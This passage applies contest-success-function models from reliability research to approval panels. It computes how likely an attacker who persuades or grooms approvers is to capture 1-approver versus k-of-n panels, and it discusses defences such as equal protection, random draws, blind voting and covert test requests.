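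Reliability researchers study this as a contest between an attacker and a defender with limited resources. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender that divides its resources between adding elements and protecting them. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over all the elements or over a subset it chooses.

A contest success function turns the two sides' efforts into a chance of winning. The most common form, as Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, explains, gives the attacker a success rate of

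s = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Dᵐ).

For each approver, A is the effort the attacker spends on persuading them, and D is the effort the organisation spends on protecting them. The exponent m sets how strongly the outcome depends on the difference in effort. If m is 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time. If the attacker spends twice as much as the defender, it wins 67% of the time when m is 1 and 97% of the time when m is 5. As m grows without limit, the probability that the side spending even slightly more wins approaches 100%.

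Now give the attacker and the organisation six units of effort each. A single approver faces six units and has six units of protection, so P(capture) is 50% for any m. If the organisation switches to a 2-of-3 panel, each member gets two units. The attacker needs only two members, so it can ignore the third and spend three units on each of the others. With m = 5, it captures each with probability

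3⁵ / (3⁵ + 2⁵) = 243 / 275 = 0.884,

and both with probability 0.884² = 0.78. Adding two approvers has raised P(capture) from 50% to 78%.

With m = 1, the same attack would succeed only 0.6² = 36% of the time. The attacker would do better to spend two units on each of the three members, which gives it a 50% chance of persuading each one and a 50% chance of persuading at least two. Switching to the panel therefore leaves the risk unchanged. Concentrating on two members works better only when m exceeds about 2.2.

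The table applies the same method to larger panels, with equal budgets. The attacker targets the number of members that suits it best and divides its effort equally among them.

| Panel | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 approver | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 of 3 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| 5 of 9 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 85% |

No panel in the table is safer than a single approver. For very large panels, the critical value of m is 2, above which P(capture) approaches 100% as the panel grows. With m = 3, for example, an attacker that targets 80% of the members captures 53% of the panel on average, which is a majority.

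The attacker's advantage comes from not having to persuade every member. If whoever spends more on a member always wins that member, the attacker needs just over k/n of the organisation's budget, which is 60% for a 3-of-5 panel and 100% for a single approver. Requiring unanimity removes this advantage because the attacker must win over everyone. With equal budgets, the attacker captures a 5-of-5 panel only 3.1% of the time for any m, but a single member can then block every request.

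The results also depend on the two budgets being equal. If the organisation has twice the attacker's budget and m is 1, a single approver is captured 33% of the time and a 3-of-5 panel 21% of the time, so the panel helps even though its members share the protection.

### What m means for people

If m is low, neither side's effort has much effect on an approver's decision, but if m is high, one more week of friendly conversation or one more training session can settle it. In Hausken's example from warfare, the machine guns and dispersed trenches of the First World War made a decisive advantage hard to gain, whereas the tanks and aircraft of the Second World War let the stronger side concentrate its force and win outright.

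Hausken calls the right value of m an empirical question, and nobody has measured it for approvers. The formula also treats the two sides' efforts as if they were in the same units, but an hour of security training may not offset an hour of grooming. It also implies that an attacker always wins against someone with no protection, although an untrained approver can still refuse. Hausken describes an alternative based on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio, which gives an undefended target some chance of holding out. The 78% is therefore a warning about what could happen, not an estimate for a real panel.

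### Panels that avoid these problems

An organisation avoids dividing its budget by giving each new approver the same protection as the existing ones. In the example, every member of a 3-of-5 panel gets six units, or 30 in total. An attacker with six units then captures the panel 3.5% of the time if m is 1, and less than once in ten million attempts if m is 5. A high m now favours the organisation because it commits more units to every member than the attacker does.

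A random draw can provide some of this benefit with fewer resources. The organisation can give all its protection to the five people drawn, while an attacker that has to act before the draw must spread its effort over all 60. If the organisation and the attacker have six units each and m = 1, every panel member has 1.2 units of protection against 0.1 units of attack, and P(capture) is 0.4%. This works only if protection given after the draw can undo what the attacker did earlier. A briefing may correct a deception, but it won't undo a bribe. *Improving System Reliability against Rational Attacks* makes a similar point about computer systems that vote, where changing the set of voting components makes it harder for attackers to work out which ones matter.

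To limit shirking, the organisation can have approvers decide separately, without seeing earlier votes, and record each person's vote and reasons. The experiments suggest that individual feedback matters as much as separation, so each approver should later learn which harmful requests they caught and which they missed. An auditor can tell them without publishing the votes.

Real harmful requests are too rare to provide much feedback. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so airports insert fake threat images into X-ray scans, as Cymek notes. US nuclear sites already stage mock attacks, and Bunn proposed using them to study how performance changes with the size of the guard force. But he warned that guards know when a test is happening, which probably hides shirking. An organisation could avoid this by mixing fake harmful requests with ordinary ones without telling the approvers.

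Such tests could detect a large loss of care but not a small one. An organisation would need about 170 reviews by people working alone and another 170 by people on panels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. A pool of 60 people could supply these with about three fake requests per person in each setting. Detecting the rise from 28% to 32% that made the panel of seven worse than the panel of five would take about 2,000 reviews at each panel size.
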